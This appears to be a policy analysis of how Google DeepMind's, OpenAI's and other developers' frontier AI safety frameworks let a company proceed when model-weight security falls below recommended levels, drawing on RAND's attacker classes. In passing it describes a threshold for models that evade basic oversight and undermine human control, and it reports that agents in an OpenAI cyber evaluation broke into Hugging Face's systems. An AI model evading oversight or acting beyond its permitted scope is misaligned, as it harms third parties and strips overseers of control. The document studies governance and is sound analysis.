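# Releasing frontier AI models whose security is below the recommended level

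## Model weights, capability thresholds and security levels

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety frameworks. These policies link dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, to the protections a company will apply once a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Eleven of the twelve policies addressed the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

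A developer may want to release a model that has reached a dangerous capability even though its weights are less secure than the developer's framework recommends. Some frameworks allow this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, allows the company to proceed if it judges its existing security adequate, perhaps because that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. The risk depends on what a thief could do with the weights, and on which thieves the recommended security would stop but the existing security would not.

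### What theft of the weights makes possible

A language model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, concentrates on the weights because they embody the computing power, data and improvements in method that make up nearly all of a model's cost. The report cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for training, but needs computing power and knowledge of the architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). An engineer can memorise the architecture before leaving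 the company, and a thief might work it out from the file itself.

The usual safeguards against misuse offer little protection once a model's weights are stolen. Whoever holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. Classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, run on the developer's servers, so they don't screen a stolen copy running elsewhere. Account bans don't stop a thief either, because running the copy requires no account. Google DeepMind wrote in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that access to the weights allows the removal of most safeguards. Theft is also permanent. A developer can patch a known jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards, but cannot recover copied weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited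 press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Frameworks separate two kinds of protection. Security mitigations, such as controls on which employees can access the weights, prevent the weights from being stolen or modified without authorisation. Deployment mitigations, such as refusals, classifiers and account bans, limit what people can do with a model that the developer itself is running. For misuse risks, Google requires adequate deployment mitigations only before a release outside the company, but its security condition also covers internal use and further development. The weights are worth stealing even before release. Release can increase the exposure further because a commercial model has to be available online, which, as RAND notes, limits how far a company can isolate it.

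### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should stop most attacks of the matching class and the classes below it.

| Class | Largest operation in the class | Typical attackers | Matching level |
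|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
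| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million, state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND words its claims more cautiously for the higher security levels. It says a system at SL3 can "likely thwart" syndicates or insiders. For SL5, it says only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations by states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable.

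RAND's benchmark for each security level is a list of concrete measures. To draw up the lists, its researchers identified 38 ways to get at a company's model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. The researchers generally placed a measure against a given method at the lowest level meant to stop attackers who could feasibly use that method, but they adjusted the lists after further rounds with the experts.

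SL2 is ordinary good practice, done thoroughly. Weights stay on servers and off laptops, staff log in with hardware keys, and the company monitors copies of the weights across its network. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system protected this way. At SL3, the defender has to assume the attacker may already be inside. Fewer people have access to the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and the company maintains two independent layers of defence. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, including physical limits on how fast data can leave the weight storage, and requires four independent layers. SL5 requires eight layers and, except in production use, keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection.

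RAND warns that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, so a company cannot reach a security level by offsetting weak defences with strong ones. Excellent software defences, for example, do not protect against a bribed engineer.

Deciding which level a real system has reached is harder than the table suggests. RAND calls such assessments "challenging and even controversial". Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but split over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also cautions that its benchmarks represent "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google quotes that caution in a footnote and explains that it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its lists of measures. When Google refers to "security level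 3", it therefore means controls generally aligned with the purpose of SL3. So the size of a shortfall, and not just whether it is acceptable, is partly a matter of judgement, although RAND does think its benchmarks can expose a company that consistently falls below expert expectations.

RAND still uses the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and extends them to the research know-how behind models, which is harder to secure than a file because it is also found in documents and conversations. It treats the two scales as separable, so a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

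### Critical levels, tracked levels and alert thresholds

A recommended security level applies once a model reaches a capability threshold. Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. It then uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close each new model is to a CCL. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power where appropriate, so that the results do not understate what a determined user could get it to do.

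Google does not run these assessments continuously, so a new version of a model could cross a CCL before the next one. It therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google analyses the risk more closely and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on mitigations. If Google concludes that the CCL is still distant and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

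Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026. A TCL marks a lesser harm, "significant" but not severe, that calls for its own proportionate response, whereas an alert threshold signals that a model is close to a CCL. Google has defined one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and another for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it can discover enough about its own deployment, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

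Google recommends no specific security level for either TCL, so whether a CBRN-capable model has a recommended level depends on whether it reaches the CBRN CCL or only the CBRN TCL. The line between the two is unclear. Both definitions describe low- to medium-resourced actors who get help from a model, and they differ in the scale of the harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for not explaining in practice where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. It also finds the definition of the stealth threshold vague, with no indication of which evaluations would show whether a model has reached it.

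### The levels Google recommends

Google names a security level for each CCL and gives its reason. For three of the five CCLs, it names "Security Level 2+", a level Google added to the scale. This level takes RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government.

| Critical Capability Level | What the model does | Recommended level | Google's reason |
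|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, so theft could be highly damaging; but the actors who would gain most are unlikely to be able to mount a theft at OC3 level |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | States might want such a model, but automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could follow a theft, so the cost to innovation of higher security is probably not warranted |
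| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with added expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly and social defences are viable, which counts against costly security |
| ML R&D acceleration 1 | Its use has substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI; but acceleration should come from models built into workflows more than from weights alone |
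| ML R&D automation 1 | Can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at comparable cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far stronger capabilities, possibly with catastrophic results; this justifies exceptional security despite the cost, but the whole field must adopt it |

(ML R&D is machine learning research and development.)

The CBRN reason seems the weakest of the five because it depends on the people who steal the weights being the same people who use them. A better-equipped group could steal the model and post it online, and the low- and medium-resourced actors in Google's definition could then get it without stealing it themselves.

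The argument that OC3 groups are not the main worry is also in some tension with Level 2+. It fits earlier versions of the framework, which recommended plain SL2 for misuse. But Level 2+ is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, almost exactly the people RAND puts in OC3 and assigns to SL3.

As published, 2+ is meant to address the same attackers as SL3 but with less protection against them. Google's examples for 2+ include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, checks of training data for tampering, red-teaming (simulated attacks) that imitates strong adversaries, and round-the-clock incident response. Several of these overlap with RAND's list for SL3. The examples omit two measures that RAND calls critical against insiders: cutting the number of people with authorised access to the weights, and hardening the software they use so that it resists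 copying. Google places similar measures at the next step, its own level 3, which may add controls against access by one person acting alone and against the removal of data. Google says only that 2+ "may include" its examples, so a particular system at 2+ could be stronger or weaker than they suggest. 2+ is still a real advance on SL2, and the GovAI commentary welcomes it as one.

### Recommended and required levels

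Each of Google's recommended security levels is its assessment of the minimum appropriate security that "the field of frontier AI" should apply to models at that CCL. In its 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind called this a collective-action problem, in which one company's security has much less social value if others do not follow. A thief who finds one developer's weights well guarded can try to steal an equally capable model from another. Google can therefore call a level a minimum and keep the option of staying below it. It says it may adjust a recommendation if, for instance, a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security.

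Other developers have stated requirements rather than recommendations. In the versions that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes from late 2025, Anthropic attached "Required Safeguards" to each of its capability thresholds, and OpenAI required appropriate security controls during the development of any model that crossed its High threshold. A developer that misses a recommended level can argue that less security is enough, but one that misses a required level must hold back, improve its security or rewrite the policy. A requirement is weaker, however, if it is imprecise. The phrase "appropriate security controls", taken alone, doesn't specify an attacker or a security level, so a company could in principle meet that requirement with weaker protection than Google recommends.

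## What Google DeepMind's framework allows when security is below the recommended level

In section 1.3.5 of version 3.1, Google sets out when it can go ahead with a model whose security is below the recommended level. The section covers what Google calls risk acceptance determination: deciding whether a model's remaining risk is low enough for the company to keep developing it or to deploy it. For a model that has reached a CCL, Google applies one test to the deployment mitigations and another to the security of the weights. The security test is a single long sentence, and a model passes if any one of these conditions holds:

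- The security applied to the weights reaches the recommended level.
- Google "otherwise" assesses that the security is adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles.
- Google assesses that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

A security exception is a way to proceed with a model whose security is below the recommended level. Judging lower security adequate is one such exception, and releasing the weights openly is another.

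### Judging existing security adequate

Google writes that it may "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate, e.g." and then describes the comparison with similar models. Because the comparison is only an example, Google does not have to make it. It could instead find its security adequate because very few employees can access the weights, because the model will exist for only a few weeks, or for a reason the framework doesn't mention. But when the comparison favours Google, it seems to be enough by itself, since Google presents it as a case of adequate security and not as one factor among several. Google can therefore cite its competitors' security when that is weak and use another argument when it is strong.

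Google gives much more guidance on deployment mitigations than on security, where it offers little beyond the comparison with similar models. For misuse risks, it lists several factors: how well the mitigations work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It also explains how each factor can change the assessment. For example, a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a large public one.

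Even that example is slightly unclear. Google may base its judgement on "mitigations already in place, if they match or exceed" the security of similar models. This most naturally reads as one example, in which Google compares its existing measures with those of its peers, because "they" has to refer to the mitigations. It could also be two examples, in which case Google might find its existing measures adequate without any comparison. The difference matters little in practice, since "e.g." allows other grounds.

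Google can also consider the drawbacks of better security. In a note on the whole section, it says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that mitigations should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". So an outsider who learns only that Google found a model's security adequate cannot tell whether Google thinks theft is unlikely or thinks the drawbacks of preventing it are too great.

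Google does not say what it will do if a model fails the security test. It writes that a model "will be deemed" to pose an acceptable risk if it passes, which makes passing sufficient but not strictly necessary. Google probably means that a failing model is unacceptable, and most readers would take it that way. It is more explicit about deployment mitigations. It writes that external deployments take place "only after" the appropriate governance function finds the risk left after mitigations acceptable, but it does not use "only" in this way for weight security.

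### Releasing the weights openly

Open release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. Google then has no control over who holds a copy, so protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose. Protection against tampering still matters until publication, because a secretly altered model would reach every user.

Open release is a much larger step than judging existing security adequate, because it makes access to the weights certain rather than somewhat more likely. Suppose that the weights would escape with probability *p* under the recommended security and *q* under the existing security, and that their escape would cause expected harm *H*. Accepting the existing security adds (*q* − *p*)*H* to the expected harm, while open release adds (1 − *p*)*H*. If *p* were 5% and *q* were 10%, both invented figures, the security shortfall would add 0.05*H* and open release would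 add 0.95*H*, nineteen times as much. The real ratio could be higher, because a thief may keep a stolen model private, while a published model is available to everyone at once. However, if equally capable models were already free to download, *H* might be small in both cases.

Google gives no formula of this kind. It doesn't name the benefits it would count, which might include research by outsiders, cheaper access for small companies or its own commercial gain. It also doesn't say how large a margin it would want before taking a step it cannot reverse.

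An openly released model would still have to pass the deployment test, because Google defines external deployment as release to anyone outside the company, which includes publishing the weights. Deployment mitigations would have to bring the residual risk to an acceptable level, which is difficult once anyone can remove the safeguards. For a misuse CCL, the most promising argument left is that similarly capable public models already have few mitigations, so the release would add little marginal risk. Marginal risk means risk above a stated baseline, here the models already available. Google does not list this consideration in its deployment test for ML R&D models. That list is also open-ended, so Google could still consider the argument, but the case for openly releasing such a model looks harder to make.

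Google nevertheless repeats the open-release condition word for word for ML R&D CCLs. The condition therefore applies, in principle, to a model that could automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Google recommends level 4 security for such a model and warns that unrestricted access to it could be catastrophic. It is hard to see how the benefits of open release could outweigh the risks in that case, and Google may simply have reused the sentence.

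### Lowering the recommended level

Google can also change the recommendation itself. In section 2.2, it writes that the recommended levels "may be adjusted if our understanding of the risks changes", and a footnote extends this to the ML R&D levels. Its examples are a model that adds little to what less secure public models can already do, and a model for which the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

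These are nearly the same grounds as for a security exception, but the effects differ. An exception leaves the recommendation in place, so if Google secures one model at 2+ when it recommends level 3, that model is still below the recommended level, and the next model at the same CCL starts with the same target. If Google instead lowers the recommendation to 2+, it can truthfully report that the model meets the recommended level, although nobody has improved its security. Because the recommendation is also Google's view of the minimum for the whole field, lowering it amounts to advising every other developer that weaker security is enough.

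Google's example of when a recommendation might change involves a single model, and Google does not say whether it would lower the recommended security level for that model alone or for all models at the CCL. A change to the published framework would be visible because Google keeps a list of past versions, and Google's corporate governance bodies review updates. However, Google does not say that every adjustment has to go through this process.

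Adjustment can also raise a level. Version 3.1 moved the recommendation for all three misuse CCLs from level 2 to 2+.

### Which models and activities the tests cover

The security test always covers more activities than the deployment test, but the gap between them depends on the threshold.

| Threshold reached | Recommended level | Security test covers | Deployment test covers |
|---|---|---|---|
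| Misuse CCL | 2+ | Further development and all deployment | External deployment |
| CBRN TCL | None | Further development and all deployment | External deployment |
| ML R&D CCL | 3 or 4 | Further development and all deployment | External and high-risk internal deployment |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | None | Further development and all deployment | External and high-risk internal deployment |

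High-risk internal deployment means use by Google employees, such as automating ML R&D or building the company's security infrastructure, that could enable severe threats. If Google keeps training a model that has reached a CCL but doesn't deploy it, only the security test of the two applies. Google may therefore need a security exception long before anyone discusses a release.

Google's schedule for assessing models doesn't quite match this scope. Google commits to a critical capability assessment, its full check against the thresholds, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. During development, it relies on alert thresholds and on lighter checks, which it typically runs after a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. Google may therefore be late to fully confirm that a model has crossed a CCL. It may also skip the full assessment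 for a low-risk external deployment, such as to a few trusted testers, if its governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. It may do this even for a model that has reached a CCL, but it then requires a safety case, a structured argument that mitigations have reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

For models that reach only a TCL, adequacy is always a matter of judgement. Google's security test for misuse still refers to "the recommended security level stated below", although the CBRN TCL has none. For the stealth TCL, Google keeps only the adequacy judgement and open release. Some flexibility makes sense for lesser harms, but without a target, nobody can say how far a model's security falls short, and releasing it is no longer really an exception.

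### How the wording changed from 2024 to 2026

Google's first framework had no exception of this kind. The company introduced one gradually, while making its recommendations more specific.

| Version | If security is not ready | Role of other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols, so that models do not reach CCLs without appropriate security | No stated condition |
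| 2.0 (February 2025) | The response "may involve" a hold until Google can apply adequate mitigations | Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Google may accept the risk "if, for example", it meets the recommended level or otherwise finds its security adequate | Matching similar models is an example of adequate security |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Google may accept the risk "if" it meets the same security test | As in 3.0, with "based on mitigations already in place" added |

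Version 1.0 was the strictest about timing. Google wanted suitable security in place before a model reached a CCL, and it proposed to stop if necessary or to use measures such as more precise evaluations to keep the model from doing so unnoticed. Its security scale ran from 0 (standard industry controls) to 4 (hardware that makes the weights generally inaccessible to people). However, Google had not yet decided which level was "appropriate" for any CCL, so it did not say what shortfall would make it stop.

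Google assigned recommended security levels in version 2.0, and Google DeepMind listed them among the key updates in its announcement. The same version weakened the wording on what would happen if Google missed those levels, saying only that the response plan "may involve" a hold. Google also added that its adoption of the protocols could depend on what the rest of the field did. That condition covered the whole framework, so in principle Google could have cited its competitors' conduct as a reason not to follow any of it.

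Version 2.0 also introduced the provision on adjusting recommended levels, with a more demanding example than the present one. Google might change a level if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, Google changed the comparison to publicly available models "that have weaker security applied", so it is enough that their developers protect them less well. The older example was also flawed, since a lack of demonstrated harm may only mean that nobody has looked or that the harm has not happened yet. But it at least considered the danger of the models, rather than only how well other companies guard them.

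Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 as Google's most comprehensive approach yet to severe risks from advanced AI. It covered more risks and was the first version with explicit criteria for accepting risk, including the security exception. Google removed the sentence saying that its adoption "may depend" on others, but gave competitors' behaviour a more specific role through the comparison with similar models. Google also dropped the reference to putting development on hold and has not restored it.

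Version 3.1 modestly tightens the framework by changing "if, for example" to "if". Under version 3.0, the deployment and security tests were only examples of how a model might qualify, so Google could have accepted a model that passed neither. Version 3.1 makes them the stated conditions. But Google can find security adequate on grounds the framework doesn't list, so it keeps much of its old flexibility in applying the security test.

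Version 3.1 appears to be the current text. Google DeepMind lists no later version on its page about the framework. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still assesses the company's new frontier model against TCLs, which version 3.1 introduced.

### A model at level 2+ when Google recommends level 3

Google could find that a model has reached ML R&D acceleration level 1 while its weights are secured at level 2+, below the level 3 that Google recommends for such a model. This case is still hypothetical because Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D in its October report, although some parts of the work were becoming automated.

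Such a shortfall could easily arise because of how Google now defines the threshold. In version 1.0, the corresponding CCL described a model that "could" significantly accelerate AI research. Version 2.0 changed this to a model that "can or has been used" to do so, and gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example. Since version 3.0, the definition has covered only a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, and Google no longer gives a figure. A model therefore qualifies only after the acceleration has happened, and by then it may have been in use at level 2+ for months. Google could avoid the gap by moving to level 3 when the model reaches the alert threshold, but it also says that it may wait until a model reaches a CCL to choose specific mitigations.

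Google can then raise the security to level 3 or lower the recommendation for this CCL. The framework also formally allows open release, but that would give the model to the people the recommendation is meant to stop. The remaining option is to judge that level 2+ is adequate.

To make that judgement well, Google would have to work out what the missing controls would have prevented. At level 3, these may include limits on access by one person acting alone and on the removal of data. Google would then need to know whether an employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, could copy the weights without those limits in place. It would also need to estimate what a thief could do with the weights.

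Google already argues that a thief would get the weights but not the research workflows that make the model so useful, to explain why it recommends level 3 and not something more costly. Using this argument again to justify level 2+ would count it twice, unless Google had new evidence that the weights alone were even less useful than it had assumed.

The comparison with similar models would be difficult in this case. Google can test whether another company's public model helps with cyber attacks, but it cannot easily test whether that model has accelerated research inside the other company, which is what the CCL requires. It would also need to know how well the other company protects its weights. Google doesn't say how many comparable models it would examine, or whether a single poorly protected one would be enough. It also doesn't say that the comparison has to involve another company. Its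 deployment test for misuse gives a "non-Google" model as an example of a public model, but its security test doesn't use that word, so an earlier Google model at 2+ might count.

If Google only continues training the model, it needs just the security judgement from section 1.3.5. If it also keeps using the model to automate research, that is a high-risk internal deployment, which also requires a residual risk assessment and a safety case. A model at this CCL has by definition already accelerated AI development, so Google would probably need both unless it withdrew the model from research. But the safety case is part of Google's evaluation of deployment mitigations. For security, Google mentions only penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and "other kinds of assessments", and doesn't ask for a written argument that 2+ is enough.

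The framework leaves other practical matters open:

- It sets no floor, so Google could in principle find level 2, or something lower, adequate for the same model.
- It sets no time limit on an exception and no date by which security must catch up.
- It doesn't say what would reopen the judgement, such as a theft from a company whose security Google had used for comparison.
- It doesn't require Google to tell anyone outside the company. Google aims to inform governments when a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but a finding of adequate security would presumably imply that no such risk exists.

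Google could still handle the case carefully. Its security staff might show that existing controls already stop a lone insider, or the company might complete level 3 within weeks while limiting the model to a small research group. The framework permits well-supported exceptions like these as well as much weaker ones.

### Whether the recommended levels are optional

One objection to these provisions is that they make the recommended levels optional. A safety framework is useful partly because a company settles its precautions before it has a valuable model and a competitor close behind. If the company can decide at that point that less security is adequate, the earlier commitment may change little, because the company would probably make any security improvement it thought worthwhile even without a framework.

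Published assessments of version 3.1 support part of this objection, although they do not address the security exception directly. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI commentary, finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's October report, the blogger thezvi complains more broadly about assessments in which developers run many tests and then decide how things look overall. He thinks this can work in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He finds the major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them will commit to anything.

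Google's defence is the collective-action argument, which is a standing part of the framework. Google writes that its recommended levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. A company that adopts strong security alone also risks falling behind, because such security costs money and slows research.

This is a reasonable argument for making some commitments conditional, particularly when several companies have similarly capable models. It is weaker when Google's model is well ahead, because a thief then can't get the same capabilities elsewhere. That may happen at the ML R&D thresholds, since a model that substantially accelerates AI research could put its developer in the lead. And if every company waits for the others to improve their security, security across the field may stay at a level that none of them would recommend.

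The argument also does not explain why Google leaves the conditions so open. Google could promise to reach level 3 once certain competitors do, or list the evidence it would need before accepting 2+. Either would protect Google from bearing the costs alone, and outsiders could check whether Google had kept to it.

The levels still have some value as recommendations. They give Google's staff a target and outsiders a reason to ask for an explanation when a model falls short. Google also says that its overall security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. But outsiders can ask only if they know about the shortfall, and the framework does not commit Google to publishing the security level that a model's weights have reached.

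## How other developers' frameworks treat the same shortfall

When a model's security is below the level Google recommends, Google can still proceed if it judges the existing security adequate, and it does not have to announce that judgement. OpenAI has a similar provision with stricter conditions. It must publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, and it must stay better protected than the competitor whose conduct it cites as the reason. But it is unclear whether the provision covers the security of model weights. Anthropic had a similar but looser clause until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Meta's release conditions include no such clause, but Meta promises only commercially practicable security for its most dangerous models, so a gap may not count as a shortfall.

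### What OpenAI requires at High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical could open a new route. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

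OpenAI's framework, like Google's, puts security first. OpenAI requires security controls while developing a High model, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For self-improvement, security controls are the only measure OpenAI lists at High, so a security shortfall would leave the main requirement unmet.

An appendix lists the practices that make up OpenAI's High security standard. The company must analyse threats from outsiders and insiders, build several overlapping layers of defence, limit each employee's access to what the job needs, and keep staff on call around the clock. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Outside auditors must check the controls regularly, and OpenAI promises to publish summaries of their findings, which could give outsiders some idea of a shortfall.

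OpenAI does not say which attackers these practices should stop. Google's level 3 refers to RAND's scale, so a security team can test its defences against a described attacker. With OpenAI's list, the team can check that layered defences exist but not whether each layer is strong enough, so a weak practice could pass. The list's status is also slightly uncertain, because OpenAI writes that it "will require" the practices but introduces the whole appendix as a set of illustrative examples.

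OpenAI's rule for Critical models is much stricter. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This halt applies before any release and, as written, does not depend on what competitors do. Google's current framework no longer mentions a hold.

However, OpenAI also writes the standard that ends the halt, and the framework sets no minimum for that standard. On a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the controls, even if it has not yet put them in place. This is probably unintended, because a later passage requires additional safety and security controls while OpenAI develops such models.

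### OpenAI's marginal risk provision

The April 2025 version of the framework introduced a section on marginal risk. In it, OpenAI considers the possibility that another company will develop or release a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to its own. The danger to the world would then already be higher, and OpenAI's safeguards could do less to reduce it. OpenAI could respond by lowering the safeguards it requires, but only if it:

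- rigorously confirms that the other developer has done this;
- assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- shares information to validate that claim.

Google attaches none of these conditions to its comparison with similar models. Its wording only requires matching a competitor, so two companies with equally weak security could each cite the other. OpenAI has to stay above the competitor, which it says is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, the least careful one could not use it to lower its standards further, because it would have no competitor below it to cite.

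The floor is only relative, though. If the provision does apply to weight security, and the other developer can stop only hobbyist hackers (RAND's SL1), OpenAI could meet this condition at SL2. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent such a drop, and OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in that risk.

The need for rigorous confirmation may limit the provision more in practice, because companies publish little about their security. OpenAI also includes models that another company has developed but not released, which would be even harder to assess from outside.

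OpenAI writes that it could change the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", so an adjustment would affect more than one model. If a competitor carelessly released a cyber model, OpenAI could lower its cyber requirements for later models too, but not its biology requirements. This is closer to Google's option of lowering a recommended level than to an exception for a single model. OpenAI sets no end date for an adjustment and does not promise to reverse it if the competitor improves.

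OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary deployment decisions, with fewer conditions. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether the safeguards for a deployment are sufficient. Among other factors, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The group could accept weaker safeguards because similar models were already available, without anyone invoking the marginal risk section. OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered a requirement, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

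### Whether "safeguards" includes weight security

OpenAI could use the marginal risk provision to excuse weak security for its model weights only if "safeguards" includes security controls. OpenAI uses the word in both a narrow and a broad sense.

Most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats safeguards and security controls as separate. Models rated High need safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. Reports to the Safety Advisory Group link each route to harm to "security controls and safeguards". The appendix covers safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions), then covers security controls under a separate heading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by an outside reader, also lists security controls and misuse safeguards separately.

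There is also evidence that OpenAI uses "safeguards" in the broad sense, which includes security. Directly after the marginal risk section, OpenAI writes of "additional safeguards (safety and security controls)" for Critical models. Its table of thresholds lists security controls under safeguard guidelines. The marginal risk section also covers self-improvement, for which the table lists only security controls at High. If "safeguards" excluded security, OpenAI would have little to adjust in that area.

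The narrow sense seems somewhat more likely, because OpenAI uses it when stating what High models need. Under that reading, the provision does not excuse a security shortfall, so a High model without the required controls breaches the framework whatever competitors do. If OpenAI means the broad sense, it can lower its security after meeting the five conditions.

Another passage might allow an exception. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". "Residual risks" could mean only those that remain after OpenAI has met its requirements. It could also include the risk from a control that OpenAI has not yet put in place, which would be an exception with no stated conditions. The first meaning fits better with the word "require" in the security standard, but OpenAI does not rule out the second.

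### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI has since published a second framework and announced a rewrite of the first, but it does not appear to have replaced the marginal risk provision.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote when releasing it in May that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document has no clause on competitors' safeguards. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels unless further mitigations sufficiently reduce that risk.

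The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes measures to protect unreleased weights, such as encryption, detailed logging and approval by several people. But OpenAI assigns no security level to any of its risk tiers, so a model's security cannot fall below a set level. Weak security would matter only as part of an overall judgement of residual risk. OpenAI does commit to documenting why it finds a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification, a commitment with no equivalent in Google's security test. For example, if OpenAI had relied on the low likelihood of theft, it could list a break-in at a similar company as a reason to reconsider.

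The planned rewrite of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* followed two events in the summer of 2026. In July, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way.

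The August post contained no new wording for the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), which still linked to the announcement of the framework's April 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Such a review could catch a security shortfall, but it does not show outsiders how secure the weights have to be.

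Astra was also the first model to which the rule on halting development could apply. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The requirements OpenAI had described ten days earlier were mainly about containing models, and included stronger isolation for software that runs model-written code and tighter limits on internet connections.

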